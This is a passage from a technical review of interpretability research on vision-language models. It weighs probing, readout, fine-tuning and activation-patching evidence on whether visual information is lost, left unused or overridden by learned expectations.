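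This result limits how much worse the model can do on images than on text. It does not imply that the model does worse, because the difference can be small even when the upper limit is large. The limit is also too loose to be useful in practice. LLaVA-1.5's language model has a vocabulary of about 32,000, so a single word carries at most ln 32,000 ≈ 10.4 nats of information. For the three VLMs, L·W alone is between 13.4 and 53.7, and even Billa's refined estimate of the factor in front is at least 20. The inequality would therefore hold even if all the information were lost.

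Billa acknowledges that the bound can be loose but uses L·W to rank models by how much they lose. The reported results do not follow this ranking. On the same recordings, L·W is 162 for the speech model Ultravox and 19.1 for the speech model Qwen2-Audio. But between the projector and the last layer, a linear probe's accuracy at identifying the speaker falls by only 8% in Ultravox, compared with 39% in Qwen2-Audio.

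The evidence that information deteriorates inside the language model comes from speech. In the three VLMs, linear probes did about as well at the last layer as after the projector, or better. In Billa's comparison of two VLMs that differ only in their encoder, the probe's accuracy at predicting the number of objects rose between the projector and the last layer, from 59.4% to 61.4% with DINOv2 and from 59.8% to 64.7% with SigLIP. The depth study found a steep decline, but its probe had access to only one patch at a time. Billa averaged the states over all positions, including the text, so the probe could use information that had moved away from the image positions.

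The evidence for a mismatch in vision comes from removing parts of the projector's output. Billa found the directions along which the output varies most, and called a direction modality-specific if the variance of text states along it was less than half as large. In the VLM with DINOv2, removing 53 such directions, which held 71% of the variance, lowered the model's prediction loss by 11.1%, as if the variation had been noise. Removing 53 random directions also lowered the loss, by 5.1%, so part of the improvement may come from reducing the variance in general. With SigLIP, all the effects were below 1%. A lower prediction loss does not necessarily mean better answers to visual questions, because those answers may depend on the removed directions.

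Billa's most convincing experiment is again about speech. Ultravox named a speaker's emotion correctly 17.3% of the time, about chance for six emotions. Billa then trained small additions to the language model's weights on this task, leaving the encoder and projector unchanged, and accuracy rose to 61.8%. Before this training, a linear probe at the language model's last layer was right 55.7% of the time, so the language model already had access to the emotion in a readable form. The original failure is therefore better described as leaving readable information unused than as the information becoming unreadable.

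### Diagrams, from patches to question tokens

The answer can also become more readable as it passes through the model. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) uses simple diagrams of five lettered nodes joined by arrows, with questions such as "What color is node A?" The team trained linear probes on Qwen3-VL-8B's states at each layer, separately for the encoder, the image positions in the language model and the question tokens.

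At first, the probes scored 100% on some patches by outputting the colour in the patch, regardless of whether it belonged to node A. The team removed this shortcut by adding training diagrams in which node A was missing and the right answer was "none". The table summarises where the linear probes succeeded after this change.

| Property | Model's own accuracy (%) | Encoder patches | Question tokens |
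|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape of a node | 95.5, 78.4 | Decodable near the node | Decodable once the question names the node |
| Number of nodes and of edges | 78.7, 83.8 | Decodable almost everywhere, even on blank background | Decodable from the first token |
| Colour and style of an edge | 80.6, 85.7 | Near chance | Decodable once the question names the edge |
| Direction of an edge | 53.9 (chance is 50) | Near chance | Above chance |
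| Two-step path between nodes | 55.9 (chance is 50) | Near chance | Slightly above chance |

The probes did about equally well on the last encoder layer and on the language model's first image states, so the projector preserved the information they could decode. Their accuracy at the image positions then changed little from layer to layer. Properties of edges became linearly readable mainly at the question tokens. A patch may contain a piece of an arrow without linearly encoding which nodes the arrow connects, and the language model can work out the connection once the question names the nodes.

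Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the model has signals for edge direction and two-step paths but fails to use them. The evidence for both signals is weak, because the researchers count any accuracy above chance as a success and, for image positions, report the best position at each layer. With 200 test diagrams and two possible answers, the accuracy of a probe that guesses at random varies by about 3.5 points across positions, and the best of 100 independent positions would typically reach about 59% by luck. The path signal at the question tokens is more consistent, appearing over a wide range of layers, but it is small. On flowcharts the model scored exactly 50.0% on both properties, the score it would get by always giving the same answer.

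For other properties, the team confirmed that the decodable states matter to the answer. At every position where a probe beat chance, they replaced the state with an average one, then compared the drop in performance with the drop from replacing states at the same number of random positions. For node shape, the targeted replacement lowered performance by 52.0 points more than the random one at the language model's first layer, 10.4 points more halfway through and no more near the end. For edge colour, the difference was still 30.7 points halfway through and again zero near the end. By then, the decodable image states contributed no more to the answer than those at random positions, which fits the earlier doubt about the depth study's last-layer result.

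### Information that the language model restores or moves

Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, damaged the encoder's output on purpose to see whether the language model could repair it. They used 567 photographs of animals and people with 2,840 marked body parts, and applied the logit lens to the patches of each part to see how highly "ear", for example, ranked among all vocabulary words. Their score is

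r = 1 − log(rank) / log(vocabulary size)

and they keep the best patch in each region. LLaVA-1.5-13B averaged roughly 0.9. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a score of 0.9 means that the right word ranks about third.

Takishita and colleagues then blocked attention between the patches of a part and the rest of the image. Blocking it only in the language model hardly lowered the scores, so the encoder normally supplies the context that makes a part such as an ear recognisable. When they blocked it only in the encoder, the language model recovered most of the loss, although recognition came at later layers than usual. Blocking it in both lowered the scores sharply.

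The 13B model recovered almost completely when the team blocked attention in only the last six of the encoder's 24 layers. The smaller models recovered less. Blocking the last 18 layers was about as harmful as blocking all 24, so leaving attention intact in the first six made almost no difference. This suggests that layers 7 to 18 do the visual work that the language model cannot replace, although the team infers that the first six do it.

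The experiment shows that language-model layers can make a visual property easier for the model's own output layer to read. The layers did not create the information, since the patches around the ear still contained normal evidence of a cat and attention could carry that evidence to the ear. Body parts may be an especially favourable case because they have common names, whereas depth relations and arrow directions have no single word that a patch could come to represent.

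A decline at the image positions can also mean that the information has moved. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, estimated how much the states in two LLaVA models reveal about the answer, and divided the total into four parts:

total = shared + image only + question only + available only in combination

The image-only part peaked in early layers and fell to about 6% of the total at the last layer, while the question-only part grew to about 82%. "Question only" describes where the information is held, and this part can include visual evidence because the question tokens have attended to the image by then. When Wu and colleagues blocked attention from the question tokens to the image, the image-only part grew, as expected if visual evidence could no longer reach the question tokens. The estimates are rough because the team averaged the states at all image positions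 and at all question positions and used an approximate method to divide the information.

### What a linear probe's failure implies

A language model is a nonlinear decoder, so it may recover information that a linear probe cannot. If depth has the form (s, s·d), attention can copy both numbers to a question token and the MLP can approximate their product. Attention copies states through a linear map, so a linear probe's failure at an image position suggests only that a single attention step would struggle to copy the finished answer from there. For edge colour, linear probes on single encoder patches did little better than chance, yet Qwen3-VL-8B answered 80.6% of the questions correctly.

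The failure is stronger evidence when few layers remain, because the model has fewer steps left to decode the information. But by then the question tokens may already contain it.

A nonlinear probe's success does not show that the language model can use the information either. Researchers train the probe on the right answers for one property, whereas the language model's weights are fixed and may not perform the same calculation. To test whether the form of the information is the obstacle, researchers could use a nonlinear probe to estimate depth from the model's middle-layer states, then add each estimate back to the same states along a single direction, where a linear probe could read it. As a control, they could add estimates from other pictures. The matching estimates would contain only information about the picture that was already in the states, so if they alone improved the model's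 answers, the original form of the depth information would be a likely cause of the model's errors.

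## The view that the language model leaves readable information unused

The language model can also fail to report an answer that reaches it in a form a simple rule could read. It may not collect the relevant vectors from the image positions, or it may collect them but not make the comparison the question requires. Supporters of this view cite readout gaps that remain after they have checked that the information gets past the projector.

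### Overlapping circles and the names of objects

Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, tested four commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on seven tasks with simple drawings. One task is to judge whether two circles overlap, and another is to count how often two bent lines cross (0, 1 or 2 times). The models averaged 58% across all seven tasks, compared with 24% for guessing. They scored 76% to 94% on the circles and 42% to 75% on the crossing lines.

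The team trained linear probes on two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B with a SigLIP encoder and Phi-3.5-Vision with a CLIP encoder, both before and after the projector. The probes solved the circle and line tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy. This is evidence against one explanation the team considers, which is that the encoder processes the picture without the question and so may not record a narrow gap between two circles that matters only for this question.

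The probes had an advantage over the models because they were trained on thousands of drawings from the same generator that produced the test. The team also could not probe the commercial models, and infers that their encoders contain at least as much information. Comparing two versions of an open model avoids both problems. LLaVA-OneVision was much better at naming the circled letter in a word with a 72B language model than with a 0.5B one, although both versions use the same SigLIP encoder.

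The other early study, *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (Zhang, Unell and colleagues, 2024), tested object naming on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. CLIP classifies a photograph by choosing the category name whose text vector is most similar to the image's vector, and it was right 74.8% of the time. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses the same encoder, gave the right name in only 22.8% of its answers. The researchers then trained a linear probe on LLaVA's final prompt token at the last layer. The probe identified the category 76.9% of the time, compared with 85.2% for a linear classifier trained on CLIP itself. Most of the category information had therefore reached the position from which the model produces its answer, so the previous section's doubts about states at the image positions don't apply here.

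The 22.8% figure exaggerates the failure, though. A list of 1,000 names does not fit into LLaVA's context, so the model had to name the object without seeing the options, and "dog" counted as wrong for a photograph of a particular breed. When Zhang and colleagues ranked all the category names by the probability the model gave them, accuracy rose to 35.3%, and it reached 47.6% when they also adjusted for the probability the model gave each name without the picture. On a dataset of car models, the same two changes raised accuracy from 0.0% to 48.8%. The method of asking and scoring therefore accounted for about half of the original gap to CLIP on ImageNet, and about 27 points remained.

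The remaining errors were more common in categories whose names are rare in LLaVA's image-and-text training data. LLaVA identified 82.7% of the photographs in categories whose names occur more than 10,000 times in that data, and 3.0% in categories whose names occur fewer than 10 times. CLIP's accuracy on the same categories shows no such correlation. The language model's earlier text training presumably included most of the rare names, so the model lacked training in connecting a picture's vectors with the name. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the category but can decode it only after enough training on examples that contain the category's name.

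### Six tasks answered without the language model

Fu and colleagues tested this view most fully in June 2025. They used four encoders: DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and a network trained to label ImageNet photographs (IN-1k below). Each encoder had its own VLM, with a two-layer projector and the same language model, Vicuna v1.5. They report that only the projector was trained when the VLMs were built.

They chose six tasks that need little knowledge beyond the pictures, and a way to answer each from the encoder:

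- Low-level matching is the point-matching task from the first section, where the match is the same spot in the same scene. Semantic correspondence and object affordance have the same format, but the match is the same part of a similar object (the left ears of two cats) or a part with the same function (two handles). All three use the cosine-similarity readout described there.
- Art style asks which of two paintings shares the style of a third. If F is a table of the last-layer patch vectors with a row for each feature and a column for each patch, the readout computes G = FFᵀ for every painting. Each entry of G measures how strongly two features occur together, summed over the patches, so it keeps texture and drops location. The readout chooses the painting whose G is closest to that of the reference.
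- 3D object awareness shows three or four pictures, all but one of the same object from different angles. The readout compares the pictures' overall vectors and chooses the one with the lowest average similarity to the others.
- Depth order asks which of two boxed objects is closer to the camera. Here the team trained a DPT head, a network that turns features from four encoder layers into a depth map, on indoor photographs with measured depths. The readout averages the predicted depth inside each box and compares the averages.

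Each table cell gives the percentage of correct answers from the direct readout, the VLM, and the VLM with a blank picture, in that order.

| Task | DINOv2 | IN-1k | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level matching | 81.9 / 17.0 / 25.1 | 71.9 / 28.7 / 24.3 | 53.2 / 18.1 / 24.5 | 63.2 / 24.6 / 24.0 |
| Semantic correspondence | 53.6 / 22.5 / 29.8 | 42.8 / 30.4 / 31.6 | 38.4 / 29.7 / 29.8 | 39.1 / 30.4 / 31.5 |
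| Object affordance | 41.1 / 15.5 / 15.4 | 38.0 / 17.8 / 16.8 | 29.5 / 17.1 / 14.9 | 24.8 / 14.7 / 16.0 |
| Art style | 67.5 / 53.0 / 44.6 | 74.4 / 53.0 / 44.0 | 76.1 / 53.8 / 43.9 | 74.4 / 42.7 / 42.8 |
| 3D object awareness | 59.8 / 31.5 / 31.1 | 48.2 / 31.1 / 31.3 | 50.3 / 32.8 / 30.7 | 58.7 / 32.0 / 30.7 |
| Depth order | 88.7 / 65.3 / 59.7 | 87.0 / 64.0 / 59.3 | 85.2 / 62.3 / 61.8 | 84.0 / 66.3 / 61.2 |

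The readout beat the VLM in all 24 cases. Averaged over the encoders, the loss from readout to VLM is largest for low-level matching, at 45.5 points. The paper's text lists depth order as the task with the smallest loss, at 21.7 points, but the losses calculated from the table are smaller for semantic correspondence (15.2) and object affordance (17.1).

A gap between the readout and the VLM does not always mean that the encoder captured the answer. With SigLIP, the readout for object affordance scored 24.8%, about what guessing among four points would give. The gap of 10.1 points exists only because the VLM scored below chance, which can happen if a model keeps choosing a letter that is rarely correct. The evidence for unused information is much stronger where the readout scores far above chance, as it does for low-level matching with every encoder.

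DINOv2 has the best readout on five of the six tasks, but the VLM built on it is best on none. Fu and colleagues conclude that VLM scores are a poor guide to the quality of an encoder, and that the common preference for CLIP-style encoders may be premature. The first conclusion is reasonable and would help explain why LLaVA did so badly with DINOv2 on the CLIP-blind pairs. The ranking of the VLMs means little, however, because most of the scores are close to chance. For art style, the scores all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 117, the number of questions *The Cost of Language* (2026) lists for that task in the BLINK benchmark. The CLIP-based VLM therefore beat the DINOv2-based one by a single question, 63 to 62.

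The VLMs' scores are also close to those with a blank picture, and Fu and colleagues found that the letters the models chose had a similar distribution in both conditions. They take this as evidence that the models ignore the images and fall back on a language prior for certain letters. "Ignore" is too strong. The paper reports how far each distribution lies from that of the right answers, using the total variation distance

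D(p, q) = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

where p_i and q_i are the shares of answers that go to option i. On 3D object awareness the distance was 0.386 with the pictures and 0.195 without them. By the triangle inequality, the two answer distributions must be at least 0.191 apart, so the pictures changed at least 19% of the answers. They just did not make the answers more accurate.

These VLMs were already dated in 2025. Fu and colleagues found similar losses in InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL, whose encoders were tuned together with the rest of the model. For newer models, *The Cost of Language* reports art-style scores of 55.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 45.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B, both lower than the simple texture comparison scores with any of the four encoders. On BLINK's relative-depth questions, which mark points instead of boxes, the two models score 79.0% and 88.7%. The weakness on art style has therefore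 persisted in newer models, but the weakness on depth order may be limited to older ones.

### Readouts inside the model, and trained prompts

To check whether information was lost between the encoder and the answer, Fu and colleagues repeated the readouts on the projector's output and at every language-model layer, for art style and the three matching tasks. The scores mostly did not drop. The main exception was DINOv2, whose readouts for object affordance and art style fell sharply at the last layer, but at that layer the image positions can no longer influence the answer. With the IN-1k encoder, the art-style readout improved in the later layers, although the VLM's own answers were right only 53% of the time.

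So the patch vectors remain comparable throughout the language model. To answer a matching question, the model still has to find the reference point and the four candidates, compare their vectors, and connect the best match with its letter. The comparison itself is within reach of an attention head, which computes a score between positions i and j as

score = (W_Q h_i) · (W_K h_j) = h_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) h_j

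up to a scaling constant. If the matrix W_Qᵀ W_K is close to the identity, the score is nearly the dot product on which cosine similarity is based. But a head has to learn such a matrix, and neither text nor ordinary captions give it much reason to do so for pairs of image patches. Fu and colleagues read only the image positions on these tasks. They cannot tell whether the model makes the comparison and then loses the result, or never makes it.

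To test whether better prompting would help, they placed one, five or ten trainable vectors in front of the question and adjusted only these vectors on 1,000 examples of each task, leaving the VLM unchanged. Accuracy rose a little with the first few vectors and then levelled off well below the direct readout, so they conclude that bad wording is not the main problem. If the language model had a procedure for matching points and needed only the right cue, 1,000 examples should have been enough to find that cue. The small gains suggest that the model lacked such a procedure, in which case the information went unused because the model had not learned to use it.

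### Advantages built into the readouts

The direct readout has an easier task than the VLM. Fu and colleagues located the marked points themselves and gave the coordinates to the matching rule. The VLM had to find the small "REF" label and the circles marked A to D, and keep track of which letter belonged to which circle. A model that could compare patches perfectly would still fail if it could not read the labels.

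The VLMs and the readout also received the pictures in different forms. These VLMs accept a single image, so the team stitched each question's pictures together at a height of 224 pixels. If the stitched image must then fit a 224 by 224 encoder input, each picture gets fewer patches than it did in the readout. To check the effect of stitching, the team gave the 3D questions to three models that accept several images. LLaVA-NeXT scored 34.0%, Phi-3 32.0% and Qwen-VL 43.0%, where chance is 32.5%. Stitching may explain part of the gap for some models, but even Qwen-VL scored well below the best readout, 59.8%.

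The depth readout has a different advantage, because its head was trained on photographs with measured depths. The 88.7% for DINOv2 depends on both the encoder and a trained nonlinear network, while the VLM had no comparable training in depth. A fairer comparison would train a similar head on the language model's states, or train the VLM on the same photographs and depths. However, the readout may also underestimate what the encoder contains, because it averages over whole boxes, including any background visible between the legs of a chair.

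The other five readouts involve no training, so in one respect they are more convincing than a probe, because a fixed rule cannot memorise the task. But the researchers chose each rule to suit its task. Someone who knows that style depends on texture and not on location will compute FFᵀ, whereas cosine similarity between patches at the same location would probably fail. Choosing the rule supplies the method, which the VLM has to work out from a question in words. Trying several rules and keeping the best would also inflate the scores somewhat, though hardly enough to turn 25% into 81.9%. The readouts show that the information is easy to extract for anyone who knows the method. They don't show whether a language model should know it, and its training offers few examples of such problems.

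### Probes before and after the language model

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the averaged outputs of the encoder, the projector and the language model. They compared the probes' accuracy with that of the model's text answers to multiple-choice questions. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B as percentages. Guessing would be right 6.6% of the time on the first three tasks and 25% on the last two.

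| Task | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Language-model probe | Text answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 |
| Dog breeds | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 |
| Bird species | 92.2 | 87.3 | 34.1 | 34.6 |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Left, right, above or below | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |

For breeds and species, almost all of the loss occurs after the projector. Chandhok and colleagues suspect that the joint training of the projector and language model is the cause, because only 0.17% of LLaVA's 665,000 fine-tuning examples concern dog breeds. This agrees with the link Zhang and colleagues found between frequency and accuracy. A larger language model reduces the loss but does not eliminate it. In LLaVA-NeXT, increasing the language model's size from 7B to 34B raised the text score for dog breeds from 31.0% to 49.4%, while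 the encoder probe's accuracy stayed at about 90%.

Better visual evidence also improves the text answers less than it improves the encoder probe's accuracy. Chandhok and colleagues blacked out everything around the object in another set of photographs. For LLaVA-NeXT, the probe's accuracy rose from 77.5% to 88.3%, but the accuracy of the text answers rose only from 67.5% to 72.3%.

If the breed remained readable and the model didn't use it, the language-model probe should have scored far above 25.9%. The low score also seems to conflict with the result of Zhang and colleagues, who read ImageNet's categories, many of them dog breeds, from the last layer of the same model with 77% accuracy. The results probably differ because the two teams probed different tokens. Zhang and colleagues used either the average over all input positions, including the image, or the final prompt token alone. Chandhok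 and colleagues say they averaged over output tokens. If these are the tokens of the generated answer, the probe mainly recovers the word the model has already chosen, which would explain why its score is usually within a point or two of the text score in the LLaVA models. In that case, a low score is weak evidence about what the model's other states contain.

The last row of the table reverses the pattern, and Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the CLIP encoder loses the arrangement of objects. They note that only about 0.2% of the examples in LAION-2B, a dataset used to train CLIP models, describe spatial relations, compared with about 35% of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples. But the scores do not support their conclusion. LLaVA-1.5-7B's text answers were correct 63.0% of the time and the 13B version's 74.0%, while a text-only language model scored 25.6% on the same questions. The extra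 accuracy must come from the picture through the encoder, so the encoder's output contained more information about the arrangement than the probe could find.

Averaging over patches is again a plausible cause, since it can hide which object is on the left but may still show that both are at the same height. A probe that can tell side-by-side pictures from stacked ones, but not which object is where, would be right half the time on this task. The encoder probes for all seven models scored between 47.0% and 50.5%.

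Whether a multimodal language model appears to count better or worse than its vision encoder depends on how the encoder is tested. *Blinded by Language*, a 2025 comparison of such models with their own vision backbones, reports that the models are 10–15% less accurate at recognising objects but considerably better at counting and at understanding relations. In the table above, however, the encoder probe scores 12 points higher than the text answer at counting. Chandhok and colleagues' results help explain the difference. CLIP scored 49.0% at counting when it matched pictures to captions such as "There are two cats", while a trained probe on its features scored 93.5%. LLaVA's 81.0% falls between the two. For relations, caption matching with CLIP scored 31.0%, about half of LLaVA's 63.0%.

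*Blinded by Language* cautions that formatting errors and failures to follow instructions can add to the measured recognition deficit, because a multimodal language model has to write out its answer and the backbone does not. The ImageNet results above support this, since LLaVA's accuracy doubled without any change to the model.

### What fine-tuning one component can locate

The most direct argument that the language model is at fault comes from fine-tuning. Fu and colleagues trained one part of the VLM at a time (the encoder, the projector or the language model) on 5,000 examples of each task. They gave each part 16.7 million trainable parameters, the size of the whole projector. They did this with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small trainable correction to them. On most tasks, training the language model raised accuracy the most. Gains on 3D object awareness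 were smaller, perhaps because the training pictures did not closely resemble those in the test.

Training the language model also reduced its preference for certain letters. On low-level matching, the distance between the distributions of its answers and the correct answers fell from 0.494 to 0.121. Training the projector lowered it only to 0.364, and training the encoder left it at 0.500. Once trained, the language model attended more to the reference point and the four candidates, most visibly in layers 4 to 6. Fu and colleagues stress that they use fine-tuning to locate the failure and do not propose it as a general fix. They conclude that the language model's ability to use its visual input is the limiting factor.

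But training one component can correct errors caused by another. Suppose the encoder represents "left" as +1 and "right" as −1, the projector reverses the sign, and the language model still interprets +1 as "left". The projector causes the wrong answers, yet retraining the language model to use the reversed code would correct them all. Gains from training a component therefore prove that changing it is sufficient to improve the answers, but not that it was defective.

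The projector also cannot learn to do the matching tasks by itself, because it transforms each patch vector separately and so cannot compare a point in one picture with a point in another. The encoder can exchange information between patches, and since the question hardly varies within a matching task, it could in principle learn to compute the answer and write it into the visual tokens. However, the answer would have to be in a form that an unchanged language model can already use. The language model's layers receive all the visual tokens and the question, and they produce the answer. If a procedure is missing altogether, it is easiest to add there, whichever component one considers responsible. Training the same number of parameters in each component does not remove this advantage.

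Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest the opposite. When they trained only LLaVA-1.5-7B's projector on ImageNet, with the correct category names as text answers, accuracy reached 85.7%, level with a linear classifier on CLIP. On the three smaller datasets, training the language model as well added at most 0.3 points. Fu and colleagues' reasoning would therefore place the fault in the projector. A simpler explanation is that the two tasks require different operations, and training worked on the component that could learn each one. To name an object, the model must translate visual vectors into something the language model already associates with the name, and a projector can learn to do this patch by patch. Matching points requires comparing patches with each other, which the projector cannot do.

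The result may also depend on how much Vicuna had learned about images. If building the VLMs changed only the projector, as Fu and colleagues describe, then the language model had trained on text alone and never adapted to visual tokens. Its weak use of them would be unsurprising, and the finding would apply only partly to current VLMs, because most of these train the language model on images too. The losses in InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL suggest that such training does not remove the gap, but Fu and colleagues did not repeat the component-by-component fine-tuning on those three models.

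The experiments support the claim that many of these errors are utilization failures, but they do not show whether the language model lacked the necessary skill or had it and did not apply it. Fine-tuning the language model on low-level matching alone and then testing it on art style would help to distinguish these possibilities. If training mainly teaches the model to use the image instead of defaulting to a particular answer letter, the art-style score should rise as well. If it teaches a procedure for comparing patches, only the matching scores should rise. Object affordance with SigLIP could serve as a control, because the readout performs at chance there. A large gain from fine-tuning on that task would mean either that the readout had missed usable information or that the language model can learn to score well on these tasks by other means.

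## The view that learned expectations override what was seen

If the language model leaves visual evidence unused, the evidence has no effect on the answer. The override view holds that the evidence does have an effect, but that a familiar answer has a larger one. For the three-legged ostrich, the margin of the true count over the familiar one can be written as

m = logit("3") − logit("2") = v − b

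where v is the contribution of the legs in the picture and b is the contribution of what the model has learned about ostriches. If the model does not use the legs, v is zero. In an override, v is positive but smaller than b. The model answers 2 in both cases, so the wrong answer alone does not distinguish them.

The expectation also depends on the picture, because the model has to recognise an ostrich before it can expect two legs. It therefore differs from the preference for certain answer letters that Fu and colleagues found with blank pictures, and a blind baseline would not measure it.

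### Familiar pictures with one detail changed

VLMBias, a benchmark by Vo and colleagues, covers animals, logos, flags, chess and other game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. Most of its counterfactual images change something countable, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo. Five leading commercial models tested in 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, averaged 17.05% accuracy on the counting questions. Instructing the models to double-check their answers or to rely only on the image raised accuracy by about two percentage points. Writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", into the picture lowered accuracy. The name makes the brand easier to recognise without making the stripes harder to count, so the drop suggests that the models' expectations contribute to the errors, not just poor counting.

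Zhou and colleagues used 197 pairs of ordinary and edited images from VLMBias. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly on the ordinary image in 138 pairs, and in 131 of those it gave the same answer for the edited image. When the team changed the question to a command, "Count the legs of this animal", the model repeated its answer in 120 of 132 pairs.

If the model were just bad at counting, its errors would be spread over several numbers, so something favours the familiar count. Learned expectations could be overriding what the model saw, or the model could be making no use of the extra leg and answering from its knowledge of ostriches. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to find evidence inside the model that the true count competes with the familiar one.

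### The true count in the middle layers

At each layer, Zhou and colleagues trained a small nonlinear probe to predict a count from 1 to 9 from the state of the final prompt token. They used ordinary photographs with questions about the number of objects, and kept only the examples that the model counted correctly (19,753 of 28,997 for the 3B model). The training data therefore included no edited animals or logos.

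The shares reported in the first section (49.8% of the 3B model's familiar-count errors and 62.5% of the 7B model's) come from these probes, using only layers where the probe was over 90% accurate on held-out photographs. In later layers, the probes increasingly favoured the familiar count, as expected if learned expectations override what was seen.

The percentages may be too high, because an image counts if a probe assigns more than half its probability to the true count at any one of several layers. Readings for individual images fluctuate between layers, and in one example they end on a number that is neither the true count nor the expected one. A useful control would be to measure how often the same probes assign more than half their probability to "3" for an ordinary, two-legged ostrich. If that rate were 30%, much of the 49.8% could be noise. By the same criterion, half of the 3B model's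 errors show no strong sign of the true count in any middle layer. Learned expectations could have overridden clear evidence in those cases only if the evidence was at other positions or in a form that the probes missed.

The probes were trained only on photographs whose objects the model had counted correctly, so the right count was always the number the model was about to give. The probes may therefore have learned to predict the model's answer instead of the number of objects in the picture. In the middle layers, this would support the override view, because it would mean that the model's internal state favoured 3 before it answered 2. In the last layers, it would make any agreement between the probes and the output unsurprising.

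### How a change in the picture reaches the answer

To find out whether the middle-layer evidence affects the answer, Zhou and colleagues compared two changes within each pair. The internal update u is the change in the probe's margin for the edited count over the familiar one when the edited image replaces the ordinary one. The output update M is the same change in the model's own logits. If the probe's margin goes from −4 to −1 and the model's goes from −2.0 to −1.7, then u = 3 and M = 0.3. For each layer, the team fitted

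M = a + β·û + error

where û is u measured in standard deviations and a is a constant for each topic, such as animals or flags. The coupling slope β is the number of logits by which the output update grows when the internal update is one standard deviation larger.

In the 3B model, β was 0.123 in layers 12 to 23 and 0.876 in the last twelve layers, 24 to 35. When the question was worded as a command, β in those last twelve layers was 0.909. Coupling also rose late in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, starting 59% and 77% of the way through the network, respectively, compared with 71% in the 3B model.

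The high slope in the last layers is not very informative, because the state there largely determines the logits and the probes had learned to predict the model's answer. The low slope in the middle layers is more informative, but errors in the probes' readings would also flatten it. The middle range starts at layer 12, but the probes' accuracy on held-out photographs rises sharply only after layer 16.

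The activation patching described in the first section tests the same question causally. The copy at each layer shows how much of the edit's total effect of 0.301 logits has reached the final prompt token by that depth and survives the remaining layers. A copy at the last layer reproduces the edited run's output by construction, so the large shift there does not show that the last layers are special.

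Most of the effect arrived at layer 27 or later. Within that layer, the shift was 0.067 for a copy made just before attention, 0.227 for one made just after it, and 0.223 for one made after the MLP. This attention step therefore brought in about half of the total effect (0.160 of 0.301) from earlier tokens. Neighbouring layers had no comparable jump.

This result fits poorly with the simplest version of the override view, in which the final prompt token holds the right count until late layers erase it. At layer 27, attention delivers evidence for the edited count. The copies do not reveal whether it also delivers the familiar count, because the bird is recognisable as an ostrich in both pictures. An expectation that contributes equally to both runs cancels out when the team subtracts one margin from the other. In the formula above, the experiment measures changes in v but does not determine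 b.

An experiment with fine-tuned layers also suggests that the errors do not arise only at the end of the network. Zhou and colleagues trained the 3B model on VLMBias pairs, which raised its accuracy on the subset they analysed from 11.6% to 65.2%. They then replaced the original model's layers with the trained ones, starting from the last. The largest gain came when they replaced the last 14 to 20 layers, which include layers well before layer 27. Replacing only the middle layers raised accuracy to 24.3%. The team treats this as a rough guide, because layers from two versions of a model may be incompatible. The training had also taught the model to describe the visual cues before answering, which could change how it uses its middle layers.

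### Answers that survive blurring

If expectations often decide the answer, many answers should stay the same when visual detail is removed. Zhou and colleagues blurred the images of twelve benchmarks in seven increasing steps, until outlines were indistinguishable at the last step. They counted an answer as unchanged only if it stayed the same at every step. A model guessing between two options would match its original answer at all seven steps once in 128 times. Averaged over the benchmarks, the share of unchanged answers was 32.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 28.7% for the 7B model and 48.1% for LLaVA-1.6-7B.

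RePOPE tests whether models can tell if a given object is in a picture. Under the strongest blur, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but 93.3% of the answers that stayed the same were right. The team takes such figures as evidence that benchmarks reward answers that do not change when visual detail is removed. But these are the same answers the model gave for the clear pictures, so the 93.3% shows only that it had originally been right on these questions about as often as on the whole benchmark.

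A model might also answer "no" whenever it cannot make out the object, which would not require any expectation about the particular scene. Every original "no" would then stay the same after blurring, and most of them would be right. About half of the answers on RePOPE did stay the same, which is roughly what this behavior would produce if half of the questions are about absent objects.

One example fits the override view better. When asked what some cows were eating, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "hay" at every level of blur, and its explanations shifted from what the picture showed to what cows usually eat. The benchmark's answer was grains, so the model was wrong even with the clear picture. This is a single case, and the blur test does not measure how many unchanged answers come from such associations.

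### Attention heads that supply a familiar colour

A more direct test is to find the components that contribute b and switch them off. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) attempted this for colours in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*. They showed models pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour this strawberry is or what colour a strawberry usually is. Each layer's attention step has several heads, which collect information separately and in parallel. For each head, they kept the picture the same and replaced the head's output at the final prompt token under one question with its output under the other. Only 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads had a marked effect, and most of these were in the second half of the network.

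The team then set the outputs of the heads that promoted the requested answer to zero. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had 9 such heads out of 576. Across five models, zeroing these heads changed 68% to 96% of the answers based on prior knowledge but only 0.8% to 7.5% of those based on the image. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the models report what the image shows by default and need a small set of heads to override it with stored knowledge.

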